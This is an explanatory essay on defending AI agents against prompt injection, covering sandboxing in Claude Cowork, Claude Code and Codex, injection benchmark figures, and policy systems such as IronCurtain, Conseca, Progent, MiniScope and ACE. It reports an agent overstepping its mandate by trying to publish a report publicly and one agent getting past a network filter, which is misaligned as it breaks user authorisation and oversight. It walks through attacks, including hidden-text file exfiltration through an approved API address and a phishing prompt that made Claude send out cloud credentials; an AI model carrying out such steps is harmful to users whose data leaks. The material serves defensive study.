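Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic did not expect them to judge shell commands. Its engineers wanted a boundary that would hold without the user's help, so the first version ran everything, including the agent loop, in a virtual machine. The virtual machine could access only two folders on the computer, the one the user had chosen and one with Claude's settings. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, in the computer's keychain.

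Cowork can connect a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. Even a simple folder limit is easy to get wrong, because a shortcut inside an allowed folder can point to a file outside it. The software has to follow the shortcut before it checks the path. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if an attacker took full control inside the machine.

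In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and planted text or a careless click can cause that program to let a command run outside it. The first version of Cowork closed this gap by having no component that could make such exceptions.

Cowork's agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine, so if the virtual machine failed to start, all of Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't even help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host computer and left only code execution in the virtual machine.

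Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. These programs run on the user's computer and connect Claude to other software. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, and updates to the machine could break them. Some had to run on the host because they needed to reach a database or another program there. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user might install, and companies can disable them on staff computers.

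Anthropic says moving the loop has a minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network available to any code that Claude runs. That is fair for code, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that the host now also handles web fetches and reads and writes files in connected folders. These operations are limited by a permission system inside the application. An attacker can therefore bypass the limits through a flaw in Anthropic's application and no longer has to break Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor, even though the engineers themselves say that the software a company builds for itself tends to be its weakest layer.

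By late 2026, Cowork had changed again. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that tasks can run on Anthropic's servers, and that users of the newest app version cannot run them locally. Claude still needs the desktop app to reach files, local MCP servers or the browser on the user's computer.

Running code in a virtual machine has another drawback for companies, because the security software they install on staff computers cannot inspect what happens inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

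### How well the model resists

A sandbox limits the damage after a model has followed an attacker's instructions. Anthropic also trains its models to follow such instructions less often. It reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and in around 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. The higher figure is more relevant to a mailbox because a stranger can write to one as often as they like.

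Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. Those figures also come from a Gray Swan benchmark, though it may have used different attacks.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports that attackers in a test of indirect injection got through to Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was given a different test, so the 0.2% does not mean that Opus 5 is weaker than Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic also reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 ran in the company's own software.

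Claude Code adds another check called auto mode, in which a second model decides in the user's place whether an action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. The first scans each tool result for attempts to hijack Claude and adds a warning if it finds one. The second is a classifier that examines risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

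Anthropic says that auto mode's classifier catches roughly 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The 83% is based on 52 real actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The figure covers the agent's own mistakes, not attacks. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

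The August figures are better. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with human testers. Apollo Research, a safety company, then attacked it with synthetic examples. The miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the programming assistant Codex with its automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. It also shows little about auto mode itself, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode.

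### Settings that ran before the trust prompt

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. Three let an attacker's input take effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a programmer might download someone else's project to review a proposed change. The project could contain a settings file, `.claude/settings.json`, that defined a hook (a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point). Claude Code read this file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and ran the attacker's command.

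Like the flaw in OpenClaw's control panel, this was an ordinary software error that did not involve the model. The sandbox probably wouldn't have prevented the error, because it covers the shell commands that Claude asks for, and Claude Code itself launched the hook.

Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs a project's settings. The engineers advise other developers to treat a newly opened folder as they would a request from the internet. The fix leaves the decision with the user, who may well click "yes" on a folder they have just downloaded to work on.

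### Credentials sent out in 24 of 25 runs

In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher played the attacker. The researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a normal request from a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code and run it. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told Claude to read the Amazon cloud account keys in `~/.aws/credentials`, encode them and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. In 25 runs of the prompt, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

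The low attack rates on benchmarks give no protection here, because most of Claude's defences compare an action with what the user asked for. This was a direct injection, in which the user unknowingly asked for the theft. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

Anthropic does not describe a patch. Its engineers argue that only limits on files and the network work in this situation, but the sandbox as documented that month provided only some of this protection by default. Sandboxed commands could read the whole computer except for certain blocked folders, so an owner who wanted to be sure the credentials were protected had to block the folder containing them. The network limit should have stopped the upload at first, but Claude Code would then have asked the user whether to allow the new address, and this user already believed that the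 request came from a colleague. An administrator can remove that choice so that the address stays blocked.

In August, Anthropic added a measure at the model layer after all. Auto mode's classifier is now supposed to never approve sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do so anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This should make the phishing attack harder, but it relies on the classifier recognising that a command would send secrets out.

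After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt in Slack for discussion, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The engineers added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Files sent through an approved address

Cowork's virtual machine could connect to only a few addresses. One was api.anthropic.com, the address through which software uses Claude, since Cowork cannot function without it. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which the security firm published in January 2026, two days after Cowork's first release, shows how an attacker could use that address to steal files:

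1. The user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user also uploads a Word file found online, which claims to be a skill for analysing such documents. It contains hidden instructions in white, one-point type, along with the attacker's API key, a code that identifies the attacker's own account with Anthropic.
3. The user asks Claude to analyse the documents with the skill. Claude follows the hidden instructions and runs a command that uploads the largest file to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's key.
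4. The proxy checks the destination, finds it on the approved list and lets the upload through. The file arrives in the attacker's account.

Cowork never asked the user for approval. The stolen file was a loan estimate with financial details and partial social security numbers. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, here, but the same upload worked against Opus 4.5 in another scenario. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the weakness in claude.ai. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged his report but had not fixed the problem when it released Cowork.

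The virtual machine worked as intended, but the proxy approved requests based only on the server's name, without checking the requested action, the account, or the data. On a service with many customers, the server's name identifies the company that runs the service but not the customer who will receive the data. Approving api.anthropic.com so that Cowork could use the model therefore also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account, including an attacker's. Anthropic now recommends treating each approved address as a "capability grant", which makes every function behind it available to an attacker.

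To fix the flaw, Anthropic added another proxy inside the virtual machine. This proxy can read traffic to api.anthropic.com and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's software.

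That repair covers only one address, and any other shared service on an approved list has the same problem. Claude Code's documentation warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for leaking data. It also says that the standard proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so a program may be able to name an approved server in the visible part of a connection but reach a different one. Owners who need more protection can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

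The cloud version of Claude Code has a narrower arrangement for GitHub. The user's GitHub credentials never enter the sandbox. Commands in the sandbox use a limited credential to send requests to a proxy, which checks details such as whether the code is going to the permitted branch. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub. This is much safer than approving all of github.com, but someone has to write and maintain such checks for each service.

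### The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's Codex competes with Claude Code and has a sandbox built from similar parts. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists Seatbelt for macOS, bubblewrap plus a filter on kernel requests for Linux, and a separate sandbox for Windows. The main difference is that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the normal permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, while Claude Code users had to switch theirs on.

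By default, commands in Codex can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and they have no network access. Even within the project, they cannot change `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings, or `.git`, which holds the project's history. This should make it harder for planted text to get the agent to change its own settings for later sessions. Codex also searches a stored index of the web by default instead of live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injections but still advises users to distrust the results.

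If a user turns on network access without the filtering proxy, commands can connect to any address. The proxy checks connections against a list of approved domains, so it does not by itself solve the problem that Anthropic had with its own address. Such filters can also fail. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had got past a network filter.

Codex handles connectors separately. It can ask for approval when a call to a connected tool is labeled as having side effects, and always asks when the call is labeled destructive. This protection partly depends on the tools' makers labeling calls accurately. Users can send the approval requests to an automatic reviewer, which checks for data theft among other things.

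### The mail request behind a sandbox

Suppose the user of a desktop version of Cowork connects a mailbox and asks Claude to read today's mail and send Alice the report. When the model generates the `send_email` call, the agent loop passes it to the mail connector, a remote service that sends the message. The call never goes through the virtual machine, so the machine's limits on files and network traffic don't apply. Claude Code has the same gap, because its sandbox covers shell commands but not connectors, which the permission system controls.

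The folder limit can stop variant A if the tax return is outside the folders Claude can access. But many people keep such documents together, and a copy may be attached to an old email that the connector can open. If Claude can reach the file, the outcome depends on how well the model resists the attack and on any check of the tool call. Auto mode's classifier would have a good chance of catching the extra message, because the user asked Claude to send a report to Alice and the call sends a tax return to someone else.

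In variant B, only Alice's address is false. The mail service is an approved destination, and data can reach the attacker's mailbox through it, just as data could reach the attacker's account through api.anthropic.com. PromptArmor's attack didn't involve connectors, but the firm warned that connectors were a major additional risk for ordinary users.

The classifier is also unlikely to catch variant B. The user wrote "Alice" without typing an address, and the classifier does not receive the emails Claude has read, so it cannot determine whether the address came from Alice or from the stranger. Anthropic knowingly accepted this limitation when it removed tool results from the classifier's input to keep out planted text. The classifier could block every address the user hadn't typed, but that would also interrupt the request when the address really is Alice's. The scan of incoming text may not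 help much either, since a false change-of-address notice need not contain any instruction to Claude.

Anthropic recommends giving tools narrow permissions. For example, a connector that could only save drafts would prevent Claude from sending the tax return on its own. With variant B, the user would still have to notice the wrong address before sending the draft. To catch it automatically, software would have to check the recipient in the tool call against the user's contacts.

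## IronCurtain and written policies for tool calls

IronCurtain, an open-source assistant that is still a research prototype, is built around checks of this kind. According to *IronCurtain Takes a Security First Approach to AI Agents*, the security researcher Niels Provos launched it on 26 February 2026 after watching OpenClaw become popular. Every action the agent proposes outside its sandbox goes through a policy engine, a component outside the model that allows the tool call, denies it or refers it to the user.

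A policy engine has more information about a tool call than a network proxy does. According to IronCurtain's website, a call such as `gmail.sendEmail` has a separate field for the recipient, so a rule can require that the recipient be in the user's contacts. IronCurtain's first release had tools for files, code repositories and the web, but none for mail. By April 2026, IronCurtain's site listed 128 Google tools, including tools for Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

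### Code Mode and Docker Mode

Provos wanted a single point that every action has to pass. In his announcement, *IronCurtain* (2026), he credits two Cloudflare engineers with the idea of having the model write code. They had argued that models are better at writing TypeScript, a common programming language, than at writing tool calls one at a time. Provos realised that this arrangement would also give him his single point. IronCurtain's Code Mode works like this:

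1. The model writes a short TypeScript program, for example one that fetches today's mail and then sends a message.
2. The program runs in a V8 isolate, a closed compartment of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It has no access to files, the network or the computer's settings. All it can do is call a fixed set of functions, each of which accepts arguments of a declared type.
3. IronCurtain turns each function call into an MCP tool call and passes it to the trusted process, which contains the policy engine.
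4. If the policy allows the call, the trusted process forwards it to the tool's server, which runs in a sandbox of its own. The credentials stay with the trusted process and the servers, so the program never handles them.

Some agents, such as Claude Code, need a full command line. In Docker Mode, IronCurtain puts the whole agent in a container with no network connection. The agent can run any command inside the container, but it can reach the outside only through relay programs on the host. One relay leads to the policy engine and another to the model's provider. IronCurtain's site also describes a third for installing software packages. The container holds a fake API key, which the provider relay replaces with the real one when it forwards a request. This would also block the theft through api.anthropic.com described earlier, provided the relay rejects requests that carry any other key.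 Provos told Help Net Security (*IronCurtain*, 2026) that both modes use the same pipeline.

IronCurtain's documents differ on how much isolation is enough. One page of its website argues that a V8 isolate is sufficient because the danger is a model that writes malicious tool calls, not one that escapes its sandbox. The README for version 0.7.2, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *@provos/ironcurtain*, recommends Docker Mode as the strongest isolation and warns that an unknown flaw in V8 could let code escape.

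### From plain English to enforceable rules

The user writes what Provos calls a constitution, a short document in ordinary English. It might say that the agent may read all the user's email and write to the user's contacts without asking, but has to ask before writing to anyone else. IronCurtain compiles this into rules before the agent starts work. The README describes five steps:

1. IronCurtain classifies the arguments of each tool by role, such as a path to read or a path to delete.
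2. A model translates the constitution into if/then rules. An expression like "my contacts" becomes a named list.
3. IronCurtain fills in the lists, either from a model's general knowledge or by querying a source such as the user's contacts database. The user can edit the result.
4. It generates test scenarios from the constitution and adds handwritten tests for protections that must always hold.
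5. It runs the scenarios through the real policy engine. A model examines any failures and proposes repairs, for up to two rounds. If the policy still fails, compilation stops with an error.

After that, the engine applies the rules without a model and denies any call that no rule covers. A few protections are fixed in the code, and the constitution cannot override them. For example, the agent can never change its own policy files or the log of its actions.

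Users can reintroduce a model at one step by turning on the auto-approver, which handles calls that would otherwise go to them. It receives the user's words and a cleaned-up description of the call, and it can approve the call or leave it to the user. For example, it can approve uploading code if the user wrote "push my changes to origin", but not if they only wrote "go ahead".

The weakest step is translating the plain-English constitution into rules. If the model mistranslates a sentence, the engine will enforce the error every time. The generated tests may not catch it, because the model may make the same mistake when writing them. The README sensibly tells users to read the compiled rules themselves, but many people choose plain English because they don't want to deal with rules.

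The published tests only check whether the rules match the constitution. Provos doesn't appear to have released attack success rates or utility scores on AgentDojo or any similar benchmark, so the case for IronCurtain rests on its design. Measurements of how well this kind of policy works have to come from other research.

### A policy for the mail request

Suppose someone writes a policy for just one request, "read today's mail and send Alice the report she asked for". It could be this short:

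```
read_email    allow if date is today
read_file     allow if path is ~/Reports/quarterly.pdf
send_email    allow if to is alice@work.example
              and attachment is ~/Reports/quarterly.pdf
all other calls: deny
```

This stops variant A in two ways. The agent cannot open the tax return, and it cannot send anything to the outside address. The message text is still unrestricted, so an injection could get the agent to paste in one of the day's other emails, but only Alice would receive the message.

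Whether the policy stops variant B depends on where the policy's author found Alice's address. If the address came from the user's contacts before the agent opened any mail, a call with the attacker's address matches no rule and the engine denies it. If it came from the day's messages, the false notice may already have put the attacker's address in the rule. The engine would then allow the attack and block a message to the real Alice.

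The file name raises the same difficulty. The user called the file "the report she asked for", and only Alice's email identifies it. A policy written before the agent reads the email has to either allow a whole folder of reports or have the user pick one.

IronCurtain uses one constitution for every task, so its rules are looser than these. Under the contacts rule above, it would ask the user in both variants, because neither outside address is in the contacts. The user could then stop variant B, but a tired user may well approve a message to "Alice" that they have just requested, and the auto-approver might make the same mistake. The rule also doesn't limit attachments, so it would let the agent send the tax return to any contact, including one whose account an attacker has taken over. If the agent is allowed to edit the contacts, an injection could make it save the false address first and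 wait for IronCurtain to refresh its list.

Provos plans to add a narrower policy for each task, which could only restrict what the constitution permits. But someone or something has to write each policy, and few users will do so for every task.

### Conseca: an isolated model writes the policy

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system developed at Google that gives this job to a separate model. This policy model receives each request, the tools' documentation and some trusted context, but no content that strangers can write. It returns a policy for that task, and ordinary code checks every proposed action against the policy. The agent's own model can read everything, including the attacker's text, because it has no influence on the policy.

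Developers decide which context to trust. In the prototype, the trusted context was the users' email addresses and mail categories, the names of files and folders, the user's name, and the date and time. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy model allowed `send_email` if the sender was Alice, the recipient had a work address and the subject contained "urgent". It forbade `delete_email` entirely. Each rule included a reason in plain English so that a person could check it.

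The rules used regular expressions, a notation for text patterns that is easy to get wrong. As printed, the recipient rule in this example matches the work domain anywhere in the address, so it would probably also accept `bob@work.com.attacker.example`. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler notation for future versions.

The tests of Conseca, published in May 2025, used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent on a Linux machine with ten simulated users. The agent attempted 20 tasks involving files and mail, and the results are averages over five trials. It completed 14.0 tasks without any policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, none under a fixed policy that forbade every change, and 12.0 with Conseca. Some tasks failed because the agent kept attempting unnecessary steps, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and could not get past the refusals.

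The security test was much smaller. The researchers planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems to another address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to do what urgent emails asked. The result is encouraging, but the test used a single, unsophisticated injection, and the paper doesn't report an attack success rate.

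Conseca should stop variant B if the trusted context includes Alice's real address. If developers built the list of trusted addresses from everyone who had written to the user, the list would also include the attacker's address. Conseca is less suited to requests that depend on instructions in an email. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The policy model cannot predict which actions this requires without reading the email, which it must not do.

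### Progent: rules that change during the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. It defines a small language in which each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. Progent applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. Developers can write fixed rules that apply to every task. In the current version of the paper, from May 2026, a model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent works.

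*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) warned that malicious text in tool results might cause Progent's policy updates to loosen its restrictions. The May version has a check for this. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P′* is a narrowing if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that *P′* allows nothing new. Any other change is an expansion. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that *P′* allows and *P* does not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval from the user or from a setting.

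Between approvals, then, the policy can only shrink:

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It would not necessarily stop variant B. Suppose the first policy allows mail to any address because the model doesn't yet have Alice's. The agent reads the false notice, and the model changes the rule to allow only the attacker's address. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change without approval. If the first policy had contained Alice's address from the user's contacts, replacing it with the attacker's would expand the policy and need approval.

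The main tests used GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept utility similar. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones.

These results mostly show that GPT-4o wrote sensible policies. Monotonic confinement contributed little, because the researchers had Progent approve every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. GPT-4o's first policy, with no later changes, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero, though a reviewer in a security test is likely to be more careful than someone dealing with their mail. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so users would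 see few prompts.

Newer models need this protection less but still benefit from it. On AgentDojo, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 alone and 0.5% succeeded with Progent. However, AgentDojo mostly tests attacks that add an extra action, as in variant A, and Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

How much to rely on models to write policies is an open question. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which frontier models both left out permissions that a task required and granted sensitive ones that it didn't.

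### MiniScope: the smallest set of account permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) computes permissions instead of having a model write them. When a person connects an app to a Google account, Google asks them to approve scopes, such as permission to read the calendar. Each scope covers a fixed list of operations. *MiniScope* takes these lists from the services' public documentation and arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, in which one scope ranks above another if it covers all the same operations and more.

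The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. Several scopes may cover the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an optimisation problem. For each scope *v*, let *x*ᵥ be 1 if MiniScope requests the scope and 0 if it doesn't. It then minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that at least one requested scope covers each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it covers. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scopes they haven't already granted, for one use, for the session or permanently. It keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and checks each call before forwarding it.

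The December 2025 evaluation of MiniScope used ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, with requests written by a language model. It compared MiniScope with models asked to choose the smallest set of permissions. Proprietary models found this set 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–7% to the agent's running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

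"Smallest" here means smallest by MiniScope's own measure, so its solver was bound to do best in the comparison. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer. Counting operations is also a crude measure of risk, since a scope that covers ten harmless operations is rated riskier than one that covers only deletion.

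MiniScope helps when an injection asks for a new kind of action. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. Deleting requires a broader scope, so MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse. It offers much less protection against either variant of the mail attack, because sending a report to Alice uses the same permission as sending a tax return to a stranger, and a scope that lets the agent read one file will often let it read the others. Zhu and colleagues accept this limit in exchange for fewer prompts.

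The numbers for the three systems aren't comparable, because Conseca's count completed tasks, Progent's count successful attacks, and MiniScope's mainly measure how well a set of permissions fits a plan. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that the field lacks agreed criteria and that researchers should also report wrongly denied calls, delays and the burden on users. The designs are easier to compare. Only a rule about arguments can distinguish Alice from a stranger, so Conseca's and Progent's policies are more useful for this request than MiniScope's, even though a model writes them.

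### Two harmless tools and a leaked key

A policy can also fail when every call is acceptable on its own. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user who lets an agent search files and, separately, lets it email a brochure as an attachment. If both permissions stay in force, the agent can later find a private file and email it to someone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about companies where several agents hold different permissions that become dangerous in combination.

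This can happen without an attacker. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new software project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key. The file-editing tool only copies a file and the Git tool only publishes a project, but together they make the key public. The researchers saw this happen with Claude Haiku 4.5.

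A policy engine like IronCurtain's could allow the copy and ask the user to approve the upload, but the user has just requested the upload and would approve it. To refuse the upload for the right reason, the engine needs to check what the copy put in the folder and what the upload would do with it.

The Brown researchers' approach starts from what a tool's code can do, because the description supplied to the model may be wrong or incomplete:

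1. A program analyses the tool's code without running it and lists its possible effects in a synopsis. For one file-writing tool, the synopsis showed that the content could reach a file and also the network. The researchers had hidden a usage reporter in the tool, and the analysis found it.
2. The analysis considers every possible input, so it cannot tell a write to the project folder from a write to a system file. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that takes its settings from the individual call. A second analysis checks that no effect bypasses these sandboxes and that the tool cannot change the settings.
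3. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the policy for that call. It refuses the call or forwards it with the appropriate sandbox settings.

Just before the upload in the GitHub example, the policy engine gets a new policy that reflects the key now in the project. The settings can cut off the network for that call or hide the configuration file from Git so that the rest of the project still gets published.

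For the evaluation, published in April 2026, Adam and colleagues recorded sessions with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 and replayed them with four kinds of protection. Each of the three scenarios had a legitimate version, in which the agent should go ahead, and a harmful version. In the first scenario, the agent saved a key and edited a startup file, and in the harmful version it put the key in the wrong folder. In the second, the agent used the tool with the hidden reporter, which was harmful only when the code was confidential. The third was the upload to GitHub. The table gives the outcome for the legitimate version first and the harmful version second.

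| Protection | Saving a key | Hidden reporter | Upload to GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / allowed |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | Blocked / blocked | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / allowed |
| Code analysis alone | Blocked / blocked | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked |
| Code analysis plus sandboxes set for each call | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked |

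The combination of code analysis and sandboxes was right in all six cases, but the researchers chose the cases and supplied the correct policies. They also told the agent whether the configuration file contained a secret. The test therefore shows that the prototype can enforce a good policy for each call, but not that a real system would detect the secret and write that policy, which may be the harder part.

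The approach also requires a lot of work from tool developers, who have to rewrite their tools to use its sandboxes. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals with Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse. The analysis does not cover shell commands, databases or outside web services. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the server has to prove through remote attestation (signed evidence from the hardware) that it is running the analysed code. The prototype limits network access by domain name, so it has the same weakness that let files leak through api.anthropic.com.

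For the mail request, this kind of code analysis could confirm that the mail tool doesn't secretly copy messages to a third party. It would not help with variant B, because the tool works as described and the false address is an ordinary argument. To catch the false address, the policy would already need to contain the correct one.

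## ACE, which fixes the plan before reading untrusted data

An agent can settle its whole sequence of tool calls before it reads anything a stranger could have written, whereas a policy engine judges each call as the agent proposes it. Developers call this approach plan-then-execute, and *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such agents, cites ACE as a formal version of it. Li, Mallick and colleagues describe the system in *ACE*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. ACE is named after its three stages, Abstract, Concrete and Execute.

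ACE is mainly a defence against malicious apps. An app here is a tool with an English description, a list of inputs and outputs, and code. The attacker may control all three for any app the user has installed. ACE also covers a legitimate mail app that delivers a stranger's message, because it treats the output of every app as untrusted.

### Three attacks on IsolateGPT

ACE was developed in response to attacks on an earlier defence, *IsolateGPT* (2024). IsolateGPT runs each app in its own process, with its own model and memory, much as the Chrome browser isolates websites. A central hub receives the user's request and passes messages between the apps. One model in the hub chooses apps by their descriptions, and another receives each app's output and decides what to run next.

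Li and colleagues attacked both models. In their example, a user asks a benign app, MetroHail, and a malicious one, QuickRide, for the fare between two streets.

- QuickRide returned a warning that all fare calculators were being used to distribute drugs. The hub stopped and reported a technical error, so the user never got MetroHail's fare.
- QuickRide returned an instruction to quote $54 for itself and an inflated $85 for MetroHail. The hub reported both numbers to the user.
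- QuickRide's description told the hub to use it instead of MetroHail. The hub left MetroHail out of the plan.

Separate processes did not prevent any of this, because text from every app still reached the hub's models.

### From request to running program

ACE keeps that text away from any model that chooses the next step. It handles a request like this:

1. **Abstract plan.** A model receives the user's request and, optionally, a trusted description of the setting. It has no information about which apps the user has installed. It makes up the "abstract apps" it would need, each with a name, a description and types for its inputs and output, and then writes a short program that calls them.
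2. **Concrete plan.** ACE discards installed apps whose descriptions are too unlike the abstract ones. A model then compares one abstract app with one installed app at a time, decides whether they match, and writes code to translate between their inputs and outputs. Before anything runs, ACE checks the completed plan against the user's rules about where data may go.
3. **Execution.** The program runs in a container and cannot call apps directly. It sends each call to an orchestrator, which is ordinary software. The orchestrator runs the app in a separate container and checks that the result has the declared type.

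The program is written in a cut-down version of Python. It can branch and loop, within limits, but cannot change a variable in place, use lists or load other code. These restrictions make it easier to work out in advance what the program could do.

All three attacks fail against this design. QuickRide's description cannot exclude MetroHail, because ACE evaluates each app separately. If QuickRide returns a sentence where the program requires a number, the user sees an error for QuickRide and the normal fare for MetroHail. QuickRide can still report a false fare, since a plausible wrong number has the right type.

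A malicious app can also get chosen by describing itself as exactly what the user needs. When several apps match, the system in an earlier version of the paper, *ACE* (2025), prefers a plan whose required privileges, such as network or file access, are a strict subset of another plan's. It breaks ties at random. This limits the damage an app can do, but ACE may prefer a malicious app that requests few privileges to an honest one that requests more.

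### Checking where data can go

The check in the second stage uses Denning's lattice. In the paper's example, each label is a set of categories, such as {medical}, {financial} or {medical, financial}. Data may flow from label *a* to label *b* if *b* contains every category in *a*. The user labels the request, and every app has a clearance, which is the most sensitive label it may receive.

Let *L*(*x*) be the label of a piece of data *x*, and *C*(*f*) the clearance of an app *f*. ACE goes through the program and applies two rules:

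- If the program itself computes *y* from *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, then *L*(*y*) becomes *L*(*y*) ⊔ *L*(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*x*ₙ).
- If the program passes *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ to an app *f*, then *L*(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(*x*ₙ) ≤ *C*(*f*) must hold, and the result gets the label *C*(*f*).

Suppose a plan loads the user's bank details, labelled {financial}, and passes them to a mail app cleared only for {personal}. Because the app is not cleared for {financial}, ACE rejects the plan before it loads the bank details.

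Having the whole program in advance also lets ACE find less obvious leaks. For example, a loop might send out a variable and then fill it with bank details, which the second pass would send. ACE catches this by repeating its analysis of the loop until the labels stop changing. It also catches leaks through a program's choices, which TaintDroid ignored. If a value depends on a test of a secret, ACE gives that value the secret's label.

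The check depends on good labels. According to the 2025 version, ACE will not detect a leak from a source the user has not labelled. The second rule also causes overtainting. If the mail app is cleared for financial data, every message it returns counts as financial, including newsletters. Li and colleagues do not formally prove that the check catches every leak, because Python's behaviour is too complex. They suggest a purpose-built planning language as future work.

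### The mail request as a plan

For "read today's mail and send Alice the report she asked for", the abstract plan might look like this in simplified form:

```
mail    = ReadMail(date="today")
file    = FindFileName(text=mail, requested_by="Alice")
address = FindAddress(text=mail, person="Alice")
report  = ReadFile(file)
SendEmail(to=address, attachment=report)
```

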